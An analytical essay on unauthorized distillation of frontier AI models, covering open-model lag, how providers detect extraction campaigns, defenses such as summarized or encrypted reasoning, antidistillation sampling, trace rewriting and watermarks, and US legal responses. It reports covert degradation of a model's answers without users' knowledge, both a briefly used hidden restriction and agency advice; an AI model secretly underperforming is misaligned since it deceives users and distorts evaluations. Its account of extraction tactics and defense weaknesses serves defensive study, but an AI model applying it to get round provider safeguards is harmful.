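*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight one. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 was at 368. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on November 4, and it grows by a day each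 day until a better open model appears. Measured on October 23, when customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's API, the lag was 52 days.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

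The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All of these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

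### Why the gap does not reveal its cause

Chinese labs could have caught up by distilling American models, but they also had ways to get more computing power. An American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Just Security. IAPS estimates that chips rented abroad add about 60 percent to China's supply. Licensed H200s are a less likely explanation so far, because the first deliveries came in August, a month after Moonshot released K3.

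Chinese labs can also copy a rival's methods without training on its models' outputs. Epoch AI noted that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. Methods spread as researchers change jobs, read each other's papers and try approaches once they know a rival has made them work.

The timing is not clear evidence for distillation either. By SCSP's figures, the gap was smallest in January 2025, more than a year before the largest campaigns Anthropic has described. It had tripled by November, even though the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese labs were distilling American models throughout that period. But American labs were adding chips over the same months, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation.

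CNAS observed that Chinese models come closer to American models in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. This may be because programming skill is easier to extract through distillation, or because Chinese labs with limited chips concentrate on skills that customers pay for. CNAS estimated that a training experiment that could separate the two explanations would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders do not have the data to run it.

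### Whether a follower can pass the leader

Student models have become more capable than their teachers in some experiments, although Xu wrote that this can never happen. Lambert gave the commercial example of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which was once ahead of the larger Opus model. He thought this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from versions of Opus.

A lab can also learn from several teacher models and then improve on them with RL. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, according to Willison. The best models from OpenAI and Google each had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, it may have used Anthropic's model to pass OpenAI and Google.

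A lab that relies on distillation would find it harder to stay ahead of all its rivals than to catch up with them. In an April memo, the White House said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). Epoch AI argued that a lab can take the lead only through its own innovations, although catching up by distillation makes that easier. Even a lab that could copy a rival's methods on the day of a release might need three months to train a new model, and the rival would use those months to improve.

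The leader can also limit access to its best models. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distill the model. A company can still use a restricted model for its own research, and a company with more chips can run more copies. Epoch AI expects this to matter more over the next few years and thinks it could widen the gap between models even if the gap in chips stays the same.

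## How providers detect extraction and protect their outputs

Anthropic can keep Mythos 5 away from the public, but it sells strangers access to its other models. A provider that does this can try to recognize customers who are collecting training data, or make its answers less useful to them. Anthropic does both, and says no single safeguard is enough.

### Checks on accounts and prompts

Providers can first stop a distiller at sign-up. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for education, security-research and start-up accounts. It can also ask existing customers to prove their identity if its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. Merchants already pay people to pass such checks, so for a large proxy service the checks probably mainly make each replacement account slower and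 more expensive to get.

The provider can also look at how an account is paid for and how it connects. Anthropic said the first pool of accounts that Alibaba's operators used relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These signals are weak on their own, because many people use virtual cards to protect themselves from theft, and a request sent through a residential proxy appears to come from the home it passes through.

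The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and accounts with as much traffic as a large business. A team of developers sharing one subscription might show the same patterns, as might a new subscriber who leaves several coding agents running overnight.

The next check is on the prompt. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognize extraction attempts. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists distillation attempts among what Fable's new classifiers look for. When a request triggers one of these classifiers, an older Opus model answers instead of Fable.

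Distillation is hard to detect with classifiers because distillers ask for things that other customers also want. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distillers may ask a model to explain its reasoning on a hard science problem, to criticize a line of reasoning, or to grade answers and justify the grades. A physics student, a journal editor and a company testing its own chatbot could send similar prompts.

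A determined lab can succeed even if a defense rarely fails. Anthropic said it rejected the vast majority of the 12,000 requests one lab sent to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, but the lab could reuse whatever worked. If a defense stopped 99.9 percent of 12,000 different attempts, 12 would still succeed.

### Why single accounts are hard to judge

Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's spring campaign. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so only 19 percent of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

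Because fraudulent accounts are rare, most of the accounts the classifier flags are honest. Before the test, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 399. The classifier is 95 times as likely to flag a fraudulent account as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to 95 to 399, or slightly less than 1 to 4. For 95 percent of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 8,000.

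Judging accounts in groups can make detection much more accurate. Suppose a provider can sort its accounts into groups of 20 that share a payment method or a schedule, and the fraudulent accounts fill 1,250 of these groups. The provider acts only when the classifier flags at least five accounts in a group. It will catch practically all the fraudulent groups, since the classifier flags an average of 19 accounts in each. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags five or more accounts in an honest group is about 1.4 in a million. Among 498,750 honest groups, the provider would expect to act against fewer than one.

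Real mistakes are not independent, so the actual improvement would be smaller. Twenty analysts at a bank may share a billing account, an office network and a prompt template, and a classifier that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge them all. The provider also has to find the groups, while proxy service operators try to hide them and mix in unrelated customers.

Grouping accounts is especially useful when each one sends few requests. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot averaged about six forwarded requests a day, but together they sent about 30,000. A provider can search the combined requests for what Anthropic considers the hallmarks of distillation: huge volume in a few subjects, repetitive prompts, and content valuable for training.

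Researchers at Oxford and in Tübingen call this batch-level detection and think it could work better than protecting answers one at a time. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) inferred from public reports that existing systems of this kind probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic did catch MiniMax's campaign while it was running, but still counted over 13 million exchanges.

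### Acting against organizations and sharing evidence

Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organization and act against all of its accounts at once, rather than banning them one by one. Otherwise, the operators may have replacements ready, as they did in the Alibaba case when Anthropic banned their first pool of accounts. But waiting for enough evidence gives the lab more time to collect answers, and a mistake would be more serious because it could cut off a whole company.

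Even a good grouping system covers only one provider's traffic. If a lab splits 300,000 requests equally across six routes, reaching three companies' models through both the developer and a cloud platform, each route carries 50,000. The joint advisory therefore recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other companies and the authorities. In April the White House announced plans to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

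Anthropic's investigation of the fake dating apps shows how providers can help each other detect misuse. The studio behind them used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic sent the relevant findings to the other labs, which could then look for the studio on their own systems.

An indicator is only useful until the operator changes it. A network address can change in minutes, while a distinctive piece of software or a payment arrangement probably lasts longer. Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links an address to a proxy service and the others trust its judgment, a customer could lose access to all of the providers' models.

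### Summarized reasoning

The other approach is to give a distiller less to learn from. Reasoning traces were the obvious thing to protect first, because student models trained on them usually do much better than those trained on answers alone.

Claude models have summarized their reasoning for customers by default since Opus 4, according to ai.rud.is. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began summarizing the remarks the model writes between tool calls, such as why it will open a certain file next. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces remarks of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. A bug weakened this second defense on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

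In Anthropic's own tests, students gained less in coding and cyberattacks from summarized transcripts. But Anthropic measured the students right after fine-tuning, and a serious lab would normally go on to reinforcement learning (RL). Javaheri and colleagues found that students trained on material derived from summaries did worse at first, but after RL they performed about as well on hard math problems as students trained on full traces. The result held for traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and an open model.

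The experiments show that a provider should test its defenses after RL as well as before. They used student models of at most three billion parameters and tested only math, so they don't show that summaries fail to protect a frontier model's programming skills. The team reported its results to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing.

A provider could leave more out of the summary, but some customers need that information. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A lab might want the same proof as training material, and removing steps would make it less useful to both. The researchers still see some use for summaries, because they make extra work for distillers and can keep passwords and keys from leaking out of the hidden reasoning.

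### Encrypted reasoning and "preserved thinking"

Claude may need its reasoning again later in a conversation, for instance when a customer asks why a program crashes and then asks for a fix. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block," which the customer's software sends back with the next request but cannot read.

Labs still found ways to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic has had to replace its protections more than once. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support page for developers, describes the latest version. The API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the block and continue.

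Anthropic first applied the rule to new accounts, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse. The rule covers API accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and all API accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

On several of the newest models, a thinking block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. If Anthropic bans an account, its operator can't easily continue from the saved reasoning on a different account. The restriction also protects ordinary users, because thinking blocks can contain private information and people sometimes share or leak transcripts.

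Some honest developers have had to change their software. Many programs save money by replacing the early messages of a long conversation with a summary, and others add reminders or switch tools partway through. All of these changes can now cause an error. Anthropic offers its own features for summarizing old messages and changing tools. Developers can also work around the error by dropping thinking blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which developers pay for.

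### Answers that make poor training material

Researchers have also tried to generate reasoning traces that people can use but student models learn little from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a method in which the teacher model sometimes chooses a different next token because training on that token would harm a student model's performance.

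The provider does not know which student a lab will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy model. It first calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would make it worse at a chosen task, such as math, and saves a second copy with that change. For each possible next token y, it then compares the two copies:

Δ(y) = [log p′(y) − log p(y)] / ε

Here p is the original proxy's probability for the token, p′ is the worsened copy's probability, and ε is the size of the change. If Δ is positive, training on that token would tend to push the proxy toward the worse version. At a temperature of 1, the teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

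t(y) × exp(λΔ(y))

where t is the teacher's normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.52. The less likely word is now slightly more likely, though either may be a reasonable choice.

A provider could also make its traces less useful for distillation by making the teacher's outputs more random. Savani and colleagues compared this method with antidistillation sampling, setting each strong enough that distillation left a student less accurate than before. Added randomness reduced the teacher's own accuracy to 20 percent, while antidistillation sampling left it at 70 percent. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so antidistillation sampling did not depend on guessing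 the right student.

That is much better than randomness, but paying customers would still get worse answers. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent, and thought even 10 percent would probably be too much for a commercial provider. At the two lower strengths, RL almost completely closed the gap between students trained on altered traces and those trained on normal ones. Only the highest strength, which made the teacher nearly useless, had a lasting effect.

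Measuring accuracy alone also misses some of the damage that protection does to outputs. A trace can reach the right answer and still be hard to read, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should measure whether protected traces remain fluent and usable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to alter only a few influential parts of each trace, so that a distiller is less likely to notice. This could matter because the joint advisory says that Chinese companies have systems for detecting countermeasures in the answers they collect.

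### Rewritten traces

Another option is for the teacher to reason normally and a second model to rewrite its reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that students have particular trouble predicting the passages in which a model talks to itself. These passages contain little reasoning but have an outsized influence on training. The paper's method rewrites traces so that they stay readable and informative but teach students less, and it worked on students of up to 32 billion parameters.

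*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* used an automated search to find the most damaging way to rewrite traces. A model proposed instructions for the rewriter, the team trained small student models on the rewritten traces, and the proposer used the students' scores to improve the instructions. The best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent and left it below 20 percent on two sets of math problems. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training lowered students' accuracy further.

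The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on one set and 22 percent on the other because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. This would be harder to repeat with a frontier model. The teacher in the study had seven billion parameters and the rewriter about 120 billion, whereas a company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. The company would also have to pay to run a second model on every trace.

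The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the damage would persist after reinforcement learning. A provider that only wants to degrade student models could withhold the traces, but rewriting them still gives customers some reasoning to read.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark might help a provider prove distillation afterward, though it does not prevent it. In a common design, the provider secretly divides possible tokens into two groups and makes its model slightly favor one of them. If ordinary text used the favored group half the time and watermarked text used it 60 percent of the time, a 1,000-token watermarked sample would contain about 600 favored tokens instead of 500, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

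Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark, even when only 5 percent of its training text is watermarked. But in the trace-rewriting study, a watermark of this type was undetectable in two of three distilled models.

The study's own watermark instead teaches the student an odd association between a secret trigger and a particular response. The rewriter inserts a statement linking the two into 10 percent of the traces. The provider later gives the trigger to a suspected student and checks for the response. The table shows results with 20 test questions per check. A false alarm means the test found the watermark in a model that had not learned from the teacher.

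| Watermark | Found in Llama student (8 billion parameters) | Found in Llama student (3 billion) | Found in Qwen student (1.5 billion) | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favored tokens | 0% | 0% | 88% | 1% |
| Replaced synonyms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inserted message, earlier method | 100% | 52% | 100% | 2% |
| Secret trigger, the study's method | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

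The synonym method detected a watermark in almost every model, including models that had never learned from the teacher, so it is useless as evidence. The secret trigger did best overall. It remained detectable after three attempts to remove it, and each attempt made the students less accurate.

The low false-alarm rates are limited evidence because the team tested only three models from two families, Llama and Qwen, though it repeated each test 100 times with different questions. An accuser would need to know how often the test goes wrong across many unrelated models. A positive result would also show only that the student had learned from watermarked text. The lab might have bought the text from a reseller or collected it from the web, and a court could not tell from the watermark how the lab got it.

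Model fingerprinting lets a developer recognize its own model after someone else has fine-tuned it, which is useful for open-weight models with restrictive licenses. It would not normally detect distillation, because a student model trained only on another model's answers has its own parameters and normally lacks the fingerprint.

### Secretly altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to reduce what the distilling lab gains. The operator of a banned account notices the ban right away, and its software switches to another account. If the answers get worse instead, the lab may spend weeks training on them before it notices.

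Altering answers is risky because the suspicion may be wrong. With the classifier in the earlier example, four out of five customers who received altered answers would be honest. They would at least notice a ban, but a customer who gets a subtly worse program might blame herself, or install it. Even when the suspicion is correct, altered answers can harm innocent people, because some fraudulent accounts carry requests from people who don't know that a proxy is involved, and the rightful owner of a stolen API key may still be using it.

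Anthropic tried hidden restrictions on Fable 5 and dropped them within days. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the original system card said that Fable would become less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic could do this by changing the customer's prompt or adjusting the model itself, without the customer knowing. Its stated aim was to avoid speeding up rival developers that might lack comparable safeguards.

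Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. If an outside laboratory tests Fable on AI research problems and it performs poorly, the laboratory cannot tell whether the model is weak or the hidden changes reduced its performance. Anthropic apologized and promised to be more open about when its restrictions apply, even if that meant Fable would refuse more requests, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails*. According to Anthropic's revised system card, dated June 11, these requests now go to an Opus model instead.

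WinBuzzer described the hidden measure as a defense against distillation, but according to The Context's account of the original card, the distillation safeguards were visible, as were those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Either way, the objections also apply to the agencies' advice, which came out three months after Anthropic had dropped its own hidden measure. A visible safeguard is easier for a distiller to study, as WinBuzzer noted, but an honest customer can also see it and complain.

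### Costs for other customers

A provider has to store requests to find patterns across them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers whose contracts now promise no storage. It mainly wants to catch cyberattacks and weapons work that no single request would reveal, but stored requests are just as useful for finding distillation. A hospital or law firm that chose Claude because Anthropic didn't store its data would have to accept the change or use another model.

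Some customers cannot or will not hand over the documents that identity checks require. If the provider in the earlier example asked every flagged account for identification and one honest customer in 20 failed to provide it, about 5,000 honest customers would lose access. Far fewer would lose access if the provider asked only groups of suspicious accounts, but some of those groups would still be offices and classrooms.

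Showing less of a model's reasoning also makes the model harder to check. An accountant who gets a wrong tax calculation might find the mistake quickly in a full trace, but a summary could leave out the step where it happened. Outside researchers who study how models reason have the same problem, so they often have to use open-weight models.

Anthropic expects stronger identity checks and protection against distillation to make stealing a model's parameters more attractive, ai.rud.is reported. This theft would be more serious than distillation because the thief would have the whole model and would not need to train a student model. Anthropic says that neither its security nor any other frontier developer's is designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

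## Legal and policy responses to unauthorized distillation

Technical defenses make extraction slower and more expensive, but a lab that gets past them has so far faced little legal risk. As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued a Chinese lab over distillation, and US authorities do not appear to have indicted or sanctioned anyone for it. The Chinese compliance specialist who spoke to Caixin Global attributed the absence of lawsuits to the lack of a clear legal definition of distillation in either country. But a provider can sue for breach of contract or report a fraud without such a definition, because contract and fraud law deal with how the lab got the answers. The harder problems are proving who was responsible and collecting damages from a company in China.

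### Breach of contract

A provider suing for breach of contract would have to show that the defendant agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The lab that distilled the model may never have agreed to the terms. If a reseller in Singapore opened the accounts, only the reseller accepted them. The provider could argue that the reseller was acting for the lab, or that the lab deliberately induced the breach, but it would need evidence of their dealings.

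The loss is also hard to price. If the reseller paid its bills, the provider made money from the accounts. The harm is that a competitor's model improved by an amount nobody has measured. A lab accused of distillation could also cite a 2024 ruling in which a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against a firm that had copied X users' posts. The judge held that X could not use state law to create what amounted to its own copyright system.

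The US and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American ones, but they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest. Alibaba has shares that trade in New York and data centers in the United States, so it would find a US judgment harder to ignore than DeepSeek would.

A lawsuit could also hurt the provider. The provider would probably have to explain how it traced the accounts, which would help later distillers avoid detection, and the defendant could ask for records of the provider's own training data.

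### Fraud and computer misuse

Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property through significant lies sent over a network or phone line. Prosecutors must also prove intent to defraud. An operator who pays with stolen cards easily meets this definition. A separate law covers the use of stolen card numbers and probably stolen API keys.

Fraud is harder to prosecute when the operator uses a false name but pays for the account in full. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ciminelli* (2023) that withholding information someone would want before making a deal does not take their property. In *Kousisis* (2025), it upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win a painting job, because he was still trying to get the customer's money. A distiller pays money and gets answers, so prosecutors would have to convince a court that the answers, or the computing time behind them, are property. They would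 also have to show that the lab knew about the fraud. A discount of more than 80 percent ought to make a buyer suspicious, but it does not prove that the buyer knew about stolen cards.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits people from accessing a computer system without authorization or entering parts of it that are off limits to them. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for a bribe had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same logic, a customer with a genuine account who trains a rival model on the answers has broken the provider's terms of service but not the Act.

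The government would have a better case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against someone who uses a stolen key or opens new accounts after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied that law against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Just Security suggested that the Act may fit the fraudulent accounts more directly than trade-secret law, but noted that an indictment would be difficult to enforce against people in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. An indicted engineer could live normally in China but might be arrested while traveling in a country that does have one, such as Canada.

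### Trade secrets

In a trade-secret case, the provider would have to show that it took reasonable care to keep valuable information secret and that the lab got it by improper means, such as lying. Claude's parameters and training methods are secret, but API customers receive only its answers, which Anthropic sells to almost anyone in a supported country. Under federal law, reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, is also not an improper means.

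Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate for trade secret protection, since Anthropic encrypts them and says that labs used tricks to extract them. The provider could also argue that the quantity of outputs taken matters. In 2020 a federal appeals court considered a case in which a bot had collected millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's website. The court held that taking enough quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. It is unclear whether a court would treat a model's abilities like a database.

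Criminal charges under the Economic Espionage Act raise the same question. Prosecutors charging the more serious of the act's two offenses must also show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The joint advisory said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which falls well short of that.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides for sanctions against foreigners who steal trade secrets. IAPS wants the government to use it against distillers. Just Security thinks these sanctions would mostly duplicate others and rest on weaker legal ground, because no court has settled whether answers extracted from a model can be trade secrets.

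### Copyright in a model's answers

A provider can sue for copyright infringement only if it owns a copyright in the text the lab copied. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, so an answer Claude wrote from a one-line prompt probably has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they might have in an answer to the customer who requested it. A Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, but the copyright belonged to the user who wrote the prompts.

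Users may therefore have a better claim than the provider. When an engineer pastes his own code into a coding agent, he or his employer usually owns that code, and he may never have agreed to let a lab train on it.

The provider might do better under Chinese competition law. Since October 2025, that law has barred businesses from using fraud, or getting around technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. The barred conduct sounds close to what Anthropic alleges. But Anthropic would have to persuade a Chinese court that Claude's answers are its data, and that it was harmed even though it refuses to sell to Chinese customers.

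### US government action

The White House first responded on April 23, 2026, with the Kratsios memo, which accused mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House promised in the memo to share information with American companies, help them coordinate with each other and develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that the memo was a policy statement and carried no sanctions. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

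The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, is mostly about military and intelligence use of AI. One clause gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies that would help secure the companies' technology, including against "malicious distillation attacks." The partnerships could involve sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses together and helping to vet staff. The memorandum does not define distillation or set any penalty for it.

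Congress has considered penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, would create the offense-like category of a "model extraction attack." This means using a closed model's answers without authorization to build or improve another model, if the person asking the questions does any of the following:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
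- uses fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the answers

Officials could infer the purpose of API queries from their volume and pattern, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs when it accused Chinese labs of unauthorized distillation.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign networks that supply their accounts, and would then publish a list of the attackers. The president could choose to freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind American sanctions. A committee of officials would also vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, BIS's export blacklist. In the version introduced in April, that vote covers only attacks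 made after the first assessment, so the campaigns described so far would not trigger it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, according to IAPS. CBO estimated that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031. In June its sponsor, Representative Huizenga, submitted the text as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). On November 15, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. News reports in December listed three chip measures in the House's version of the annual defense bill, and H.R. 8283 was not among them.

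The other bills are at an earlier stage. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, announced a Senate bill with a similar aim on August 5. The bill was referred that day to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is one of its sponsors, and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* records no later action. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a House bill that would have NIST write guidance for companies.

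### What a blacklist would add

American exporters need a license to send a company on the Entity List anything covered by its listing. To add a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe," based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to Just Security, the evidence about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax meets this fairly low standard.

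BIS had not added anyone to its Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Two of the accused companies were already on the list for other reasons. BIS added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military.

A listing would mainly cut off the accused labs' access to chips, since Anthropic already refuses their business and they have no lawful access to Claude. BIS currently considers H200 sales to Chinese companies case by case, and a listing with a presumption of denial would override that policy. This would matter a good deal to Alibaba, which had approval to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, if Nvidia resumed shipping them. A listing would not stop Alibaba from sending prompts through a proxy, because American law generally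 does not treat a prompt as an export.

Zhipu's case shows that a listing may do little to prevent distillation. Anthropic accused the company of running a distillation campaign about 17 months after BIS listed it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House China committee, cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The listing didn't stop Zhipu from distilling, though Zhipu might have gone further with better access to chips.

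Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries. Just Security cites cases in which they did so within weeks and continued the restricted work. BIS wrote a rule that would automatically cover subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Full sanctions under IEEPA would go well beyond chips, freezing a lab's American property and barring Americans from doing business with it, which could affect payments, cloud hosting and licenses. Just Security proposes escalating to them in stages. After using the Entity List, the government would ban American cloud companies from providing the labs with computing for training, and would sanction proxy operators and the individual engineers involved. It would block the labs themselves only if they continued the distillation. The threat of full sanctions may be more useful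 than the sanctions themselves, because a lab that has already received the maximum penalty has little reason to change its behavior.

### The July 2026 industry letter

Some large American technology companies oppose broad restrictions on distillation. On July 24, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with the unauthorized acquisition of data, according to Caixin Global. They described distillation as a ubiquitous and essential technique for evaluating and improving models, and as part of an open-source tradition dating from the 1980s. They argued that policymakers should address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures rather than sweeping restrictions.

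There is a strong case for writing laws against unauthorized distillation so that they don't restrict legitimate uses. A hospital might train a small model on a large one's answers so that patients' records never leave its own computers. A university team might have one model grade another's essays. If a law made such work risky, careful organizations would stop first, while a lab that already uses false identities would carry on.

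Hansen, who supports H.R. 8283, showed the confusion the letter warned about by describing distillation itself as a process that uses false accounts. The bill, by contrast, calls authorized training "a legitimate research method" and excludes it from the definition of an attack. But breaking a provider's terms meets that definition even without deception, so the provider would partly decide who could face sanctions. The bill also applies to any foreign attacker, not just those from China or Russia. A Danish start-up that used its real name, paid its bills and trained a small competing chatbot on GPT's answers could be listed as an attacker.

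In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) called the bill a strong starting point but wanted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. Requiring deception as well as a breach of terms would address the Danish case and still cover nearly everything Anthropic alleges.

Some of the signers benefit from open-weight models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them, and Hugging Face depends on developers releasing them. Microsoft's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because the company had joined OpenAI in accusing DeepSeek the year before.

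### The dispute over American labs' own training data

Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 drew a good deal of mockery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that the company had agreed the previous September to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors had accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale," according to Just Security.

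American labs reply that training on published work is fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the judge agreed in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but not that the company could build a permanent library from pirated copies. The parties settled before a trial over those copies. The case shows that Anthropic was willing to get training material from sources it had no right to use, though not that the training itself was illegal.

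Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic is a closer parallel to Anthropic's own complaint about the Chinese labs, although Reddit did not allege the use of fraudulent accounts. Reddit accused Anthropic of collecting its users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, even after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic disputes this.

Just Security argues that the two kinds of conduct differ because of those accounts, and that American courts can hold American labs responsible. This is a fair answer to the charge that the two are equivalent, though less reassuring to a writer who cannot afford to sue. Just Security's main argument is that the government has its own reason to act, whether or not American labs behaved well, because it needs to keep American AI capabilities out of China's military. That reason would justify action against labs that support China's military, but it is a weaker justification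 for protecting an American company from ordinary foreign competition.

### China's position

China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique and says the American accusations have no legal basis. That is partly right, since neither country has a law against distillation as such, but accusations of using stolen cards and false identities do have a legal basis. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models.

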